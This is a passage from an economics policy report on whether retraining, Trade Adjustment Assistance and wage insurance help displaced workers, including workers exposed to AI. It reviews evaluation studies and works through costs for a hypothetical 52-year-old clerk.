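where P is the chance of completing, A is the gain from the credential, and C is the gain from the credits that a dropout has earned. In Florida, vocational certificates raised earnings by 20 to 30 percent, but only about 40 percent of students completed their programmes. If A is 25 percent and C is 9 percent, enrolling raises earnings by about 15 percent on average. The true figure is probably lower, because nobody assigned these students by lot and the abler ones may be more likely to finish.

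Results from other countries are similar. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed in a 2018 meta-analysis. Average effects were close to zero in the first year and grew two to three years after the programme ended, especially for training. Older workers gained less. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review of 40 programmes, found that training raised the chance of finding a job by an average of 2.6 percentage points, close to the 2 to 3 points in Roodman and Massenkoff's review. *Skills Training Programmes for Unemployed Workers in Developed Economies* (Bazzoli, De Fraja and colleagues, 2026) examined courses in north-east Italy that admitted people by a rule unrelated to their job prospects, which is almost as good as a lottery. Participants spent 5 to 6 percentage points more of their days in work, and the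 gain lasted into the fourth year, but it came mostly from people under 30.

Average programmes can still be worth paying for. The typical one in Roodman and Massenkoff's review lasted six months and cost about $13,000 per person. The government got more than half of that back through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall. The average gain was $1,000 a year, though Workshift, a news outlet that covers education and work, took a figure of $800 from the full report. But a gain of $1,000 would leave the 52-year-old with $14,600 of the $15,600 annual loss.

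### Programmes built around employers

A sector programme trains people for jobs in one industry that is hiring locally, and employers in that industry help plan the training. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues re-examined four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes and reported earnings gains of 14 to 39 percent in the year after training (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Sectoral training*, 2022). Most participants had low incomes and no college degree.

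Some of the gains have lasted. Holzer reports that Project QUEST, which supports mostly female students on healthcare courses at Texas community colleges, raised earnings for up to 11 years. Year Up offers young adults internships and training in information technology or financial services. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews social programmes, found Year Up's effects very consistent across cities and groups of participants.

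According to Workshift, the successful programmes screen applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and track which skills local firms want. Holzer also lists support services for trainees. Employer involvement makes a course less likely to teach skills nobody is hiring for, a risk workers take when they choose a course alone. In WorkAdvance, a trial of four providers, earnings rose most where the provider had long experience of this kind of training and kept it closely matched to employers' demand.

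Screening makes the results harder to generalise. Researchers randomly choose who gets training from the applicants who pass, so the trials give a fair estimate of its effect on those people but no estimate for the people turned away. A 52-year-old office worker might not pass, or might not be eligible to apply.

Copies of these programmes often fail. The Center for Employment Training was an early success, but attempts to reproduce it elsewhere in the 1990s disappointed. A later federal project tested ten career programmes over six years, and only Year Up produced lasting earnings gains. *What Works at Scale?*, a review of recent trials, found that most programmes were small, concentrated in the largest cities, and tested on people who did not represent the wider population. Roodman and Massenkoff report that a provider can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to judge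 local demand.

Other reports are more hopeful. Abt Associates' *Building Back Better Opportunities for America's Young Adults and Businesses* (2021) estimated that Year Up returned $1.66 for every dollar spent, and that the government could reach a million young adults by paying half the cost, $14,000 each. American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) also said that sector training could expand widely, but that it would need changes such as shorter routes into jobs. Shorter programmes might work, but trials of the longer ones can't show whether they do. Small trials also can't show how many trainees take jobs that other applicants would have got, which matters more as a programme grows.

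### Who gets training

In Mathematica's trial, only 31 percent of people with access to federally funded training received any in the first 15 months. Some preferred to find a job, and others did not qualify or applied after the money had run out. The programme does reach people with little education, as 77 percent of participants had no more than a high school diploma. In the CIO Dive survey, by contrast, employers' AI training went more to staff with four-year degrees. People over 25 make up about a third of community college students, and an early study of displaced workers found that few of the older ones enrolled.

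Employers mostly train the staff they already have. In an August 2024 survey described in the New York Fed blog post *AI and the Labor Market* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), most firms that expected to use AI within six months planned to retrain workers, and far fewer planned to change their headcount. This retraining doesn't help people a firm has already let go or young people it never hired. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) found in an experiment that firms would cut training as generative AI took over tasks. Less than a third of the average cut happened while firms still needed trained specialists, and the rest came from lower demand for the occupation.

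Many jobseekers also don't want the courses on offer. Public employment agencies in Italy run short, free classes for occupations with worker shortages, but few people signed up, according to Harvard Business Review's *Want workers to reskill?*. In *Unwilling to Reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,100 unemployed Italians to choose between hypothetical courses. Participants were willing to pay to train as IT assistants, but would have needed compensation to train as construction technicians. Beliefs about pay and status explained part of the difference, but the most important factor was whether people could see themselves in the job.

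The jobseekers randomly chosen to receive information about wages and job prospects became more interested in retraining, and more of them engaged with a real course. Delfino and colleagues found that the information worked best for people who had been too pessimistic about the jobs and could imagine doing them. Providing information costs little, but a 52-year-old clerk who can't imagine working on a building site is harder to help. The study did not test whether people who took the courses went on to earn more.

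### Retraining when AI threatens the old job

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on exposed workers. It uses federal records of 1.6 million training spells between 2012 and 2023 and scores each occupation by how many of its tasks a machine could perform. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most exposed. Only 22 percent of the spells had occupation codes, and the study also required complete earnings records and personal details, which left about 108,000 spells. It matches each trainee with a similar person from an equally exposed occupation who had received only job-search help.

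Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, a gain of roughly 14 percent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for another exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. In an updated version of the paper with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed occupations.

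A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, would be more than the best sector programmes achieve and enough to replace most of the 52-year-old's lost pay, but that figure may be too high.

These workers were not randomly assigned to training, and caseworkers may have picked people who would have done well anyway. The records cover only three quarters after the programme, and the main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter, although adding the others barely changed the result. The average trainee had earned about $40,000 a year before the programme. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warned in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) against concluding that everyone should join a training programme.

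The gains were also largest when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps workers more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. Card, Kluve and Weber found some evidence of the opposite, that programmes work better in weak labour markets. If Hyman and colleagues are right, retraining would help least during a wave of AI layoffs, when the most people would need it.

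Moving to safer work may also be less common than their results suggest. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) covers 23 million records from the same federal programme and finds that the programme rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. The two studies can both be right, because most of these people probably received only job-search help. The programme recorded fewer than 2 million training spells over a similar period.

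There is even less evidence that courses in AI itself help. In 2025, Hyman and colleagues called research on AI reskilling "virtually nonexistent." *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports an experiment in which recruiters judged invented CVs that listed different AI skills. Certified skills helped most in technical jobs, and software engineers with an online certificate had up to a 72 percent chance of an interview. The experiment didn't test whether a course raises a displaced clerk's pay. Oduro and Akanegbu (2026), in *(404) Job Not Found*, describe disadvantaged workers who took online AI courses and bootcamps and ended up in short-term, low-wage work.

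AI may also weaken training programmes that worked in the past. Year Up prepares young adults for entry-level jobs in technology and finance, but the trials that built its reputation took place before young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations began to fall.

Not every worker exposed to AI will need retraining. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed American workers are in occupations where people could, on average, change jobs well. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, have little capacity to adapt because of low savings, age, narrow skills or few local openings. Women make up 86 percent of this group. Effective retraining would help these workers most, but they have the least money to live on while they train.

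### What a year out of work must earn back

The 52-year-old who turns down the $700-a-week job to study for a year gives up $36,400. The extra pay needed each year to recover that sum is

g = K / Σ (t = 1 to n) 1 / (1 + r)^t

where K is the $36,400, n is the number of years the gain lasts, and r is an interest rate, here the 5 percent that Davis and von Wachter used. Course fees would raise K.

| Years the gain lasts | Extra pay needed each week | As a share of the $700 wage |
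|---|---|---|
| 3 | $257 | 37% |
| 5 | $162 | 23% |
| 10 | $91 | 13% |
| 14 (to age 67) | $71 | 10% |

The community college gains of 7 to 10 percent would add $49 to $70 a week. Even the highest gain would fall just short of recovering the $36,400 if it lasted until the worker was 67, and a 7 percent gain that faded after five years would recover only about $11,000. Hyman and colleagues' first estimate, $1,470 a quarter or $113 a week, would recover the full amount in about seven and a half years, if a gain observed for nine months lasted that long. The sector programmes' 14 percent gain would take about nine years and their 39 percent gain less than three, but those percentages come from people with lower pay and might not apply to this worker.

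Shorter courses cost less. The typical six-month programme would cost the worker $18,200 in lost wages, which they could recover by earning $35 a week more until age 67, but Roodman and Massenkoff found an average gain of $19 a week. A year of study also costs less in a slump, when the worker might have had no job to give up, which may be one reason Card, Kluve and Weber found better results in weak labour markets.

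Income support would do more to make retraining worthwhile for the worker than any plausible improvement in the courses. If the worker could draw $500 a week in unemployment benefits for the first 26 weeks of study, the private cost would fall to $23,400, and the unemployment insurance fund would pay the other $13,000. The gain needed to break even over ten years would drop from $91 a week to $58, which community college students have achieved.

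## Why did Trade Adjustment Assistance reach so few workers?

For sixty years, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the United States paid displaced workers an income while they retrained, but only if they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Under TAA, the 52-year-old could have drawn $500 a week for the whole year of study instead of only the first 26 weeks, and the government would have covered the course fees. The year would then have cost the worker $10,400, which an extra $26 a week would repay in ten years.

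Few displaced workers received Trade Adjustment Assistance because somebody had to file a petition, a federal investigator had to agree that trade was to blame, and the worker then had to hear about the decision and enrol in time. Two large evaluations reached opposite conclusions about whether the program helped those who did receive it.

### How a worker qualified

Workers could not apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance individually. Three or more from the same workplace could petition the Department of Labor within a year of losing their jobs, or their employer, union or state job centre could file for them. Between 1974 and 2016, groups of workers filed 38 percent of petitions, companies 36 percent, and unions and job centres 13 percent each (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*).

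An investigator in Washington then examined whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, which was the legal test according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Investigators could subpoena company records, and they looked for sales lost to imports, production moved abroad or, from 2002, either of these at a supplier or customer. Approval applied to a workplace, so anyone it laid off between one year before the petition and two years after the decision could claim assistance, even if they had not signed the petition.

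Approved workers could get tuition for two years or more. Once their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, they could also draw a weekly payment of the same size, usually on condition that they were in full-time training. Under the last set of rules, the benefits and the weekly payments together could run for 130 weeks. At $500 a week that comes to $65,000, five times what the 52-year-old would get from 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. The programme also paid 90 percent of the cost of looking for work in another area or moving there, but very few people used this, and it made up less than 0.1 percent of spending. It also offered a tax credit for health insurance and, for workers aged 50 and over, a temporary top-up to a lower wage.

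### Sixty years of changing rules

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed trade adjustment assistance to a presidential commission, which rejected it by 16 votes to 1. According to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), John F. Kennedy adopted the proposal as a senator, and as president made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which offered help for workers in return for lower tariffs. Kennedy argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

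The 1962 law that created Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, none of the 26 applications succeeded, so workers continued to bear the risk themselves. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, the tariff commission that judged the applications interpreted it even more strictly, and the White House seems to have paid little attention. The first approvals came in November 1969.

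In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test and required a decision within 60 days. Officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The Reagan administration then judged claims more strictly, and Congress cut the payments. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied, and one expert at the time suspected that many workers thought the government had abolished the programme.

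Later expansions mostly came as concessions in trade negotiations. In 1993, alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress made workers eligible if their plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, as part of a deal to extend the president's power to negotiate trade agreements, it added workers at firms that supplied parts to companies hurt by imports. The 2009 stimulus law made the largest change by opening the programme to service workers. Officials approved about 280,000 people in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980, partly because of the recession.

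Those rules expired in February 2011, and Congress brought service workers back that October. Under the next renewal, in 2015, new petitions from service workers became ineligible on July 1, 2021, and a year later the programme stopped considering petitions at all. Clerks and call-centre staff at service firms could therefore qualify in at most about a dozen of the programme's sixty years.

The House of Representatives voted to extend the programme in November 2021 and again in February 2022, each time as part of a much larger bill. The first bill became law without the extension, and the Senate left it out of its version of the second. When the programme lapsed, the Department of Labor announced that only Congress could reauthorise it. By the 2023 fiscal year it had 6,886 participants left, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a fact sheet. Leibenluft said in March 2026 that the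 programme served only people approved before the lapse, and that the second Trump administration had proposed ending it altogether. The State of Connecticut tells workers that the Labor Department may not accept new petitions "until further notice". Someone who loses a job to imports now has only the help available to any other unemployed person.

### How many workers got through

According to the fact sheet, the program has served more than 5 million workers since 1974. That figure probably counts everyone covered by an approved petition, which is more than the number who got help. Hyman counted petitions covering an estimated 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016, and investigators approved petitions covering about 63 percent of those workers, or 5.2 million.

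Many approved workers never used the programme. In the mid-2000s, only about half of them received what *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) calls a significant service, such as training, extended benefits or the health insurance credit. Among those who did, over 90 percent drew extended benefits and about half got training that the programme paid for. If these shares held throughout, about 63 of every 100 workers named in a petition were approved, 32 used the programme and 16 got training it paid for.

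That leaves out workers for whom nobody filed a petition. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s cost as many as 2 million American jobs. Leibenluft compares this with the roughly 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered from 2004 to 2006, fewer than 50,000 of whom entered training. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a total for several years and the others are annual. If the losses took six years and TAA continued at the same rate, it would have covered about 780,000 people and trained fewer than 300,000, or less than 15 percent of the 2 million. Even these figures overstate TAA's reach, because they include workers hurt by imports from other countries.

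Not all of the 2 million needed two years of support. In the records that Fallick and colleagues studied, about 40 percent of workers displaced in 2005 had a new employer by the end of the quarter. But TAA selected workers by whether someone at their workplace knew about the programme and whether an investigator accepted their case, not by how much they would struggle.

### Where workers dropped out

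When researchers visited state offices in 2004, they found very few petitions for workers at supplier firms, whom Congress had made eligible two years earlier. Officials thought that many of these workers didn't know they qualified, that they were hard to identify, or that the rules were too strict. Petitions from companies also succeeded about 22 percentage points more often than those from job centres, perhaps partly because companies have the sales records that prove a case.

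Approval also depended on which investigator handled the case. About 80 percent of the workers in Hyman's study had an investigator who approved between 20 and 80 percent of cases. Some investigators got harder cases than others, but approval rates still differed widely between investigators within the same industry. Hyman takes this as a sign that most applications came from industries where it was hard to tell whether trade had caused the layoffs, a difficulty that would recur with AI.

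After approval, the state got a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers, inviting them to a local office that checked each person's eligibility. Under the 2002 rules, workers lost the extended benefits unless they enrolled in training within 8 weeks of the approval or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever came later. Congress wanted workers to start training quickly, but some local staff thought the deadline rushed workers into choosing a course. States responded by issuing many waivers, which let people keep receiving payments without training but created a lot of paperwork.

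Leibenluft blames a lack of commitment, slow delivery and too little control for workers. Politicians treated the programme as a bargaining chip in trade deals and rarely funded it properly. In the 1980s, states had to reapply for administrative money every year, so they couldn't hire permanent staff. Workers often waited months or years between the layoff and the first service. Then they had to choose a new occupation while still upset about losing the old one. Leibenluft also thinks officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones.

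Leibenluft's counterexample is the "automation funds" that some unions and employers negotiated in the 1960s. At the meatpacker Armour, the fund's administrators learned from early failures and adjusted their mix of relocation money, retraining and other help as plants closed. The funds did not undo the damage, but they could change their approach without an act of Congress. They also covered only workers whose union was strong enough to negotiate one.

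Business groups and conservatives wanted a strict test because they feared paying people whom trade had not harmed, and the nearly 700,000 approvals in 1980 showed how quickly the bill could grow. Hyman points out that approval could also encourage layoffs, because a company that knew its staff had qualified might dismiss people it would otherwise have kept, expecting the government to support them.

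Leibenluft's explanation fits the 1960s and early 1980s, when approvals depended on how strict officials were. It is less complete for workers who were approved but didn't take part. Some may have gone straight into new jobs or found the process confusing. Over two years, those who didn't take part worked and earned, on average, about as much as similar unemployed people outside the programme.

### What the help did for those who got it

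In 2004 the Department of Labor commissioned a full evaluation from Mathematica, the firm that ran the job-centre trial, and Social Policy Research Associates. The evaluators could not assign workers to the programme at random, because every approved worker had a legal right to the benefits. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead compared participants from 26 randomly chosen states with unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas who had lost their jobs at about the same time. It paired participants with non-participants who had similar propensity scores, which estimate a person's probability of being in the programme from characteristics such as age, schooling, pay and years in the job.

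Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the matched group, and 51 percent earned a credential, compared with 21 percent. They earned far less than the matched group for the first two years, as expected for people in training, and still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Younger participants had caught up by then, but older ones had not. Among participants who had trained for an occupation and had jobs in the fourth year, only 37 percent were working in that occupation, close to the 41 percent in the job-centre trial.

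*The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012), part of the programme's evaluation, put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, as reported by D'Amico and Schochet. Participants bore $26,837 of this because their extra benefit payments did not make up for lower earnings over an average of 80 weeks in the programme. Everyone else bore the other $26,965, a little over half of it in programme costs. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched group from the fifth year until they retired.

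In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen (2013) cited the evaluation as proof that the programme was ineffective and costly, and Gramm and Solon still rely on such studies. The calculation leaves out any value TAA had in making trade agreements politically possible. D'Amico and Schochet thought that even a modest contribution to this would outweigh the costs, but the evaluation did not measure whether TAA made one.

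Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones, rather than using matching. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to which investigators had time, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get either kind more or less by chance. Hyman measured leniency as the share of an investigator's other cases that were approved, and linked petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers. As in a training trial, the gain per approved worker is the difference in average earnings between the two groups divided by the difference in their approval rates.

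Getting an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. If workers who got that investigator earned an average of $300 a year more, the gain would be $300 divided by 0.06, or $5,000 a year, for each worker whose approval depended on the investigator.

Hyman found that approved workers gave up about $10,000 while training, but ten years later had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. Roughly a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year, except in states where training courses ran longer. Hyman argues that it faded because short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

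In areas with high unemployment, workers approved for TAA were about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 50 points more likely to change industry. Hanushek and colleagues found that the workers who lost least after a layoff had made the same changes quickly. TAA may have helped by pushing people to move or change industry, though Hyman couldn't tell whether it did so through skills, information or money to live on.

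Even with these gains, Hyman estimated a modest return to society of 0 to 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy. The taxes on the workers' extra earnings did not cover the programme's cost.

The $50,000 estimate is also less certain than it looks. Hyman's average gain after training, about $10,000 a year, would total roughly $92,000 over nine years. The two estimates probably differ because the ten-year total counts people as earning nothing in the years after they disappear from the records, while the annual average leaves those years out. Both point to a gain, but its size depends on what happened to the people who dropped out of the records.

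### Why the two evaluations disagree

| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers studied | People who used the programme | Approved workers, whether or not they used it |
| Compared with | Similar unemployed people outside the programme | Workers in the same industry whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Petitions from | November 2005 to October 2006 | 1990 to 2011 |
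| Years followed | 4 | 10 |

The comparison group probably matters most. Matching can only balance what researchers can observe. Two machinists may have the same age, schooling and pay, but one may have lost a job because the whole local industry was collapsing, and the other because the employer had one bad year. In Hyman's data, a direct comparison put approved workers $964 a year behind rejected ones. Comparing workers in the same records by how lenient their investigators were gave a large gain from approval.

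Mathematica's matched group also included people who had found work soon after claiming benefits. Most participants had been out of work long enough to use up their unemployment insurance, since the extended payments began only then. When the researchers compared participants only with people who had also used up their benefits, the gap in fourth-year earnings disappeared, and those who had trained were more likely to be in work by the end. This second comparison probably overstates the programme's benefits, because the promise of extended payments may have led some people to stay unemployed longer. Schochet and colleagues treat the first estimate as a lower limit and the second as an upper limit.

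The recession of 2007 to 2009 added to the problem. The workers in their sample had lost their jobs in fairly good times, but about half of those who trained finished after the downturn had begun, when their counterparts had mostly been back at work for some time. Hyman's study covered a longer period, which included more favourable conditions. Hyman found gains nearly twice as large for workers laid off in counties with above-average unemployment, even though these workers gave up more pay while training, probably because they trained for longer. This result is closer to Card, Kluve and Weber's evidence on weak labour markets than to Hyman's later results for AI-exposed trainees.

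The shorter follow-up explains less than it seems to, because the gains in Hyman's results appeared as soon as the training ended and were largest early on. A four-year study should have caught some of them, though D'Amico and Schochet reasonably warned that four years might be too few to capture the benefits of long courses.

About half of the participants in Mathematica's evaluation drew the extended benefits without training through the programme, and they did worst. Those who trained came closer to catching up, although people who choose training may differ from those who don't. In a 2011 study that Leibenluft cites, Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci also found no clear employment gain for participants overall, but estimated that training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points.

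Hyman's design also has weaknesses. The records came from 24 states, not including Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin. The matched workplaces were mostly stand-alone factories and made up about 13 percent of workplaces with petitions in the period. The sample left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year, so the results may not apply to better-paid office workers. The method estimates the effect only for workers whom a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject, not for groups so clearly hurt by trade that every investigator would approve them.

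Hyman's estimate is the better guide to whether investigators should have approved more petitions, because it comes from the workers whom looser approval would have added. If the estimate is right, a worker rejected by a strict investigator lost the chance of about $50,000 in extra earnings, partly because of which investigator was free to take the case. If every new participant had instead fared like those in Mathematica's evaluation, admitting more people would have cost society about $54,000 each, and the strict rules would have saved money. Hyman's estimate doesn't cover workers for whom nobody filed a petition, and nobody knows whether they would have gained as much.

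## Does wage insurance get people back to work?

Instead of taking a long training course, workers aged 50 and over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could take a lower-paid job, and the government would pay part of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) estimates that 50-year-olds who could claim this help went back to work about three months sooner than people who couldn't, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. Researchers who ran trials in Canada and Germany found much smaller effects.

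### How the payment works

Wage insurance starts when unemployment benefits usually stop, at the beginning of a new job, provided that job pays less than the old one:

payment = s × (old wage − new wage)

Here s is the subsidy rate, the share of the gap that the fund covers. Most schemes also set a cap and a time limit. Under the US rules, s was one half, payments were limited to two years and $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The two years began when the worker found a job or when unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first, so someone who took a year to find work had about 18 months of payments left.

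The 52-year-old whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $700 would get half the difference, $150 a week, and reach the $10,000 cap after 67 weeks. Including 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, the worker's income over the two years after the layoff would total $77,600, or 75 percent of what the old job would have paid, compared with 65 percent without wage insurance. Once the payments ended, the worker would bear the whole gap again. If the gap stayed at $300 a week until age 67, the worker would lose about $226,000 in wages, and wage insurance would cover less than 5 percent of that.

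Insurers don't sell wage insurance on any meaningful scale. Hyman and colleagues suggest that the reasons include adverse selection and the lack of collateral that also makes banks reluctant to lend for training.

### Why it might shorten a job search

Suppose the 52-year-old is drawing $500 a week in benefits, has an offer of $700, and could expect an offer of $900 after ten more weeks of looking. Waiting costs $200 a week, or $2,000, which the better job would make up in ten weeks. With wage insurance, the $700 job brings in $850 a week and the $900 job brings in $950. Waiting now costs $3,500, which the better job would take 35 weeks to make up, so the worker has much more reason to take the first offer.

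Economists describe this choice with a search model, in which the worker picks the lowest wage worth accepting, called the reservation wage. In the simple version that Hyman and colleagues use, jobs and subsidies last for ever, and the reservation wage r satisfies

p(r) − b + c(e) = e × [β / (1 − β)] × G(r)

The function p is pay including any subsidy, and b is the unemployment benefit. Search effort, e, is measured as the chance of getting an offer in each period, and c(e) is the burden of that effort on the worker. β is the value today of a dollar received in the next period. G(r) is how much better an offer is, on average, than a job at the reservation wage r, counting any worse offer as zero. The left side is what the worker gives up by refusing a job at wage r, and the right side is the expected gain from continuing to search.

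Wage insurance adds most to the lowest wages, so workers lose more by refusing a poor offer and gain less by finding a better one. This lowers r, the lowest wage they will accept. They also search harder, because any job paying less than their old one is now worth more relative to staying unemployed. Both changes shorten the time out of work.

The model's prediction for the wage in the new job is less clear. Accepting lower offers should reduce people's pay, and the lower pay may continue after the subsidy ends. But offers also tend to get worse the longer someone is unemployed, so a worker who takes a job in the third month may get a better one than they would have been offered in the ninth. Early supporters of wage insurance also hoped the subsidy would support people through their first years in a growing industry while they learned the work.

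### What happened to Americans at age 50

The age limit in the US scheme made it possible to compare people who lost a job just after turning 50, and could claim wage insurance at once, with otherwise similar colleagues a few months too young to claim. Hyman and colleagues linked petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance to payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia. They followed 76,500 workers who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms, up to the end of 2013.

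The comparison has a flaw, because disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and some people who get it stop working. A drop in employment from that cause would hide some of the benefit of wage insurance. To remove it, Hyman and colleagues used the 48,500 workers in their sample whose petitions the Department of Labor had rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not claim wage insurance. The estimate is then

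effect = (jump at age 50, approved workers) − (jump at age 50, rejected workers)

Two years after the layoff, approved workers just above age 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be employed than those just below it. Among rejected workers, the older group was 7.7 points less likely to be employed. The estimated effect is the difference between these two gaps, 16.5 points.

Nearly half of that figure comes from the drop among rejected workers. Including that drop is valid only if approved workers would have had the same drop without wage insurance. Evidence from age 55 supports this assumption. The disability rules loosen again then while the wage insurance rules stay the same, and employment among approved workers fell by about as much as it had among rejected workers at 50. Without the comparison to rejected workers, the estimate would still be 8.8 points.

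Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the gain had faded to nothing by the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, excluding the subsidies, a gain of 27 percent over the $68,630 that ineligible workers earned. About two-thirds of the earnings gain came from being in work more often. Ineligible workers were jobless for nearly six quarters on average before finding a new job, and eligible workers for about one quarter less. About 80 percent of each group eventually found work.

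Workers who could claim wage insurance did not take visibly worse jobs than ineligible workers. Their first new employers were no smaller or younger, their pay grew as fast, and they changed employers no more often. They were also no more likely to move to another industry or county, so the subsidy did not help people into growing industries as hoped, at least at this age. About 63 percent of ineligible workers changed industry within three years even without it.

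Hyman and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 3 percent in the pay one would expect from the type of firm. Eligible workers' own starting pay was slightly higher, but this estimate is less precise, and its margin of error includes a drop of about 11 percent.

Hyman and colleagues favour the explanation that the time saved made up for the lower wages workers were willing to accept. In their data, people who found a job after one quarter recovered much more of their old pay than people who took two quarters. This fits the view of Fallick and colleagues that time out of work itself causes much of the loss. Hyman and colleagues caution, however, that people who find jobs quickly may be better candidates to begin with. When they simulated a job market in which offers did not worsen with time, wage insurance reduced time out of work by about 40 percent less than when offers did worsen.

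The estimated earnings gain of $18,260 over four years may be too high. In a survey of workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance, only 53 percent knew that wage insurance existed. If only those workers changed their behaviour, each would have gained about $34,000, half of what ineligible workers earned over the four years. The share who knew was probably higher in the main sample, since Hyman and colleagues chose firms where they predicted that many workers would claim. Even so, their job-search model predicts that wage insurance would shorten the first spell out of work by only about half a quarter, which is half the effect they measured, though within the margin of error. Choosing firms in other ways gave earnings gains between $12,000 and $22,000.

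Unlike most displaced people, the workers could also have drawn long unemployment benefits while training. Those benefits might have made the subsidy unusually effective, because they made it easier to stay out of work. But when Hyman and colleagues cut the benefits in their model from ten quarters to the usual two, the predicted effect shrank by at most 7 percent.

### Whether the scheme paid for itself

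Hyman and colleagues calculated that wage insurance saved the government more than it cost. They assumed payments of about $2,970 per eligible worker, the average claim of $5,600 multiplied by the share of workers who knew of the scheme. Administration added $149. They estimated that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker over four years from lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, for a net saving of about $7,700.

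They present the result as a ratio:

value per public dollar = what the help is worth to workers / (programme cost − government savings)

By most estimates, each dollar of net public spending on higher unemployment benefits gives workers between 40 cents and a dollar of value. The training offered under Trade Adjustment Assistance gives them $2.70 per dollar. Wage insurance has a negative net cost to the government, so both workers and taxpayers gain.

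A little over half of the savings came from unemployment benefits, and an ordinary scheme would save less on them. Workers approved for trade assistance could draw benefits for well over two years, so each quarter they worked instead saved public money. Most other Americans have used up their benefits after 26 weeks, so getting them back to work in the ninth month instead of the twelfth saves nothing on benefits. Without any savings on benefits, the extra taxes would still cover the cost of $3,119.

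Wage insurance would also pay for itself with a much smaller effect on employment. If the savings on benefits shrink in proportion, it breaks even at about 29 percent of the measured effect, or roughly five fewer weeks out of work. But if the effect were half as large as measured, as the search model suggests, and there were no savings on benefits, the extra taxes would not cover the cost.

Hyman and colleagues also left out some likely savings, such as lower spending on disability insurance and any taxes on gains after the fourth year. But their largest omission makes the scheme look better, because they assumed that nobody else lost out. A subsidised worker who takes a job may be taking it from another applicant, who then stays on benefits for longer.

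### Why Canada and Germany saw less

In the mid-1990s, the Social Research and Demonstration Corporation tested wage insurance in Canada by enrolling 8,144 displaced workers in five cities and offering an earnings supplement to half of them, chosen by lottery. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010), a talk by the corporation's president, describes the results. Germany's scheme, Entgeltsicherung, was open to unemployed people aged 50 and over from 2003 to 2011 and had different rules.

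| | United States, 2009–2022 | Canada, 1995–96 trial | Germany, 2003–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 and over | Workers with at least three years in the lost job | Unemployed people aged 50 and over |
| Share of the gap | 50% | 75% | 50% of the net gap, then 30% in the second year |
| Main limit | $10,000 in total | C$250 a week | Earnings up to the social security ceiling |
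| Entry rule | New job before the two-year window closes | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Apply before starting the job, with 120 days of benefits left |

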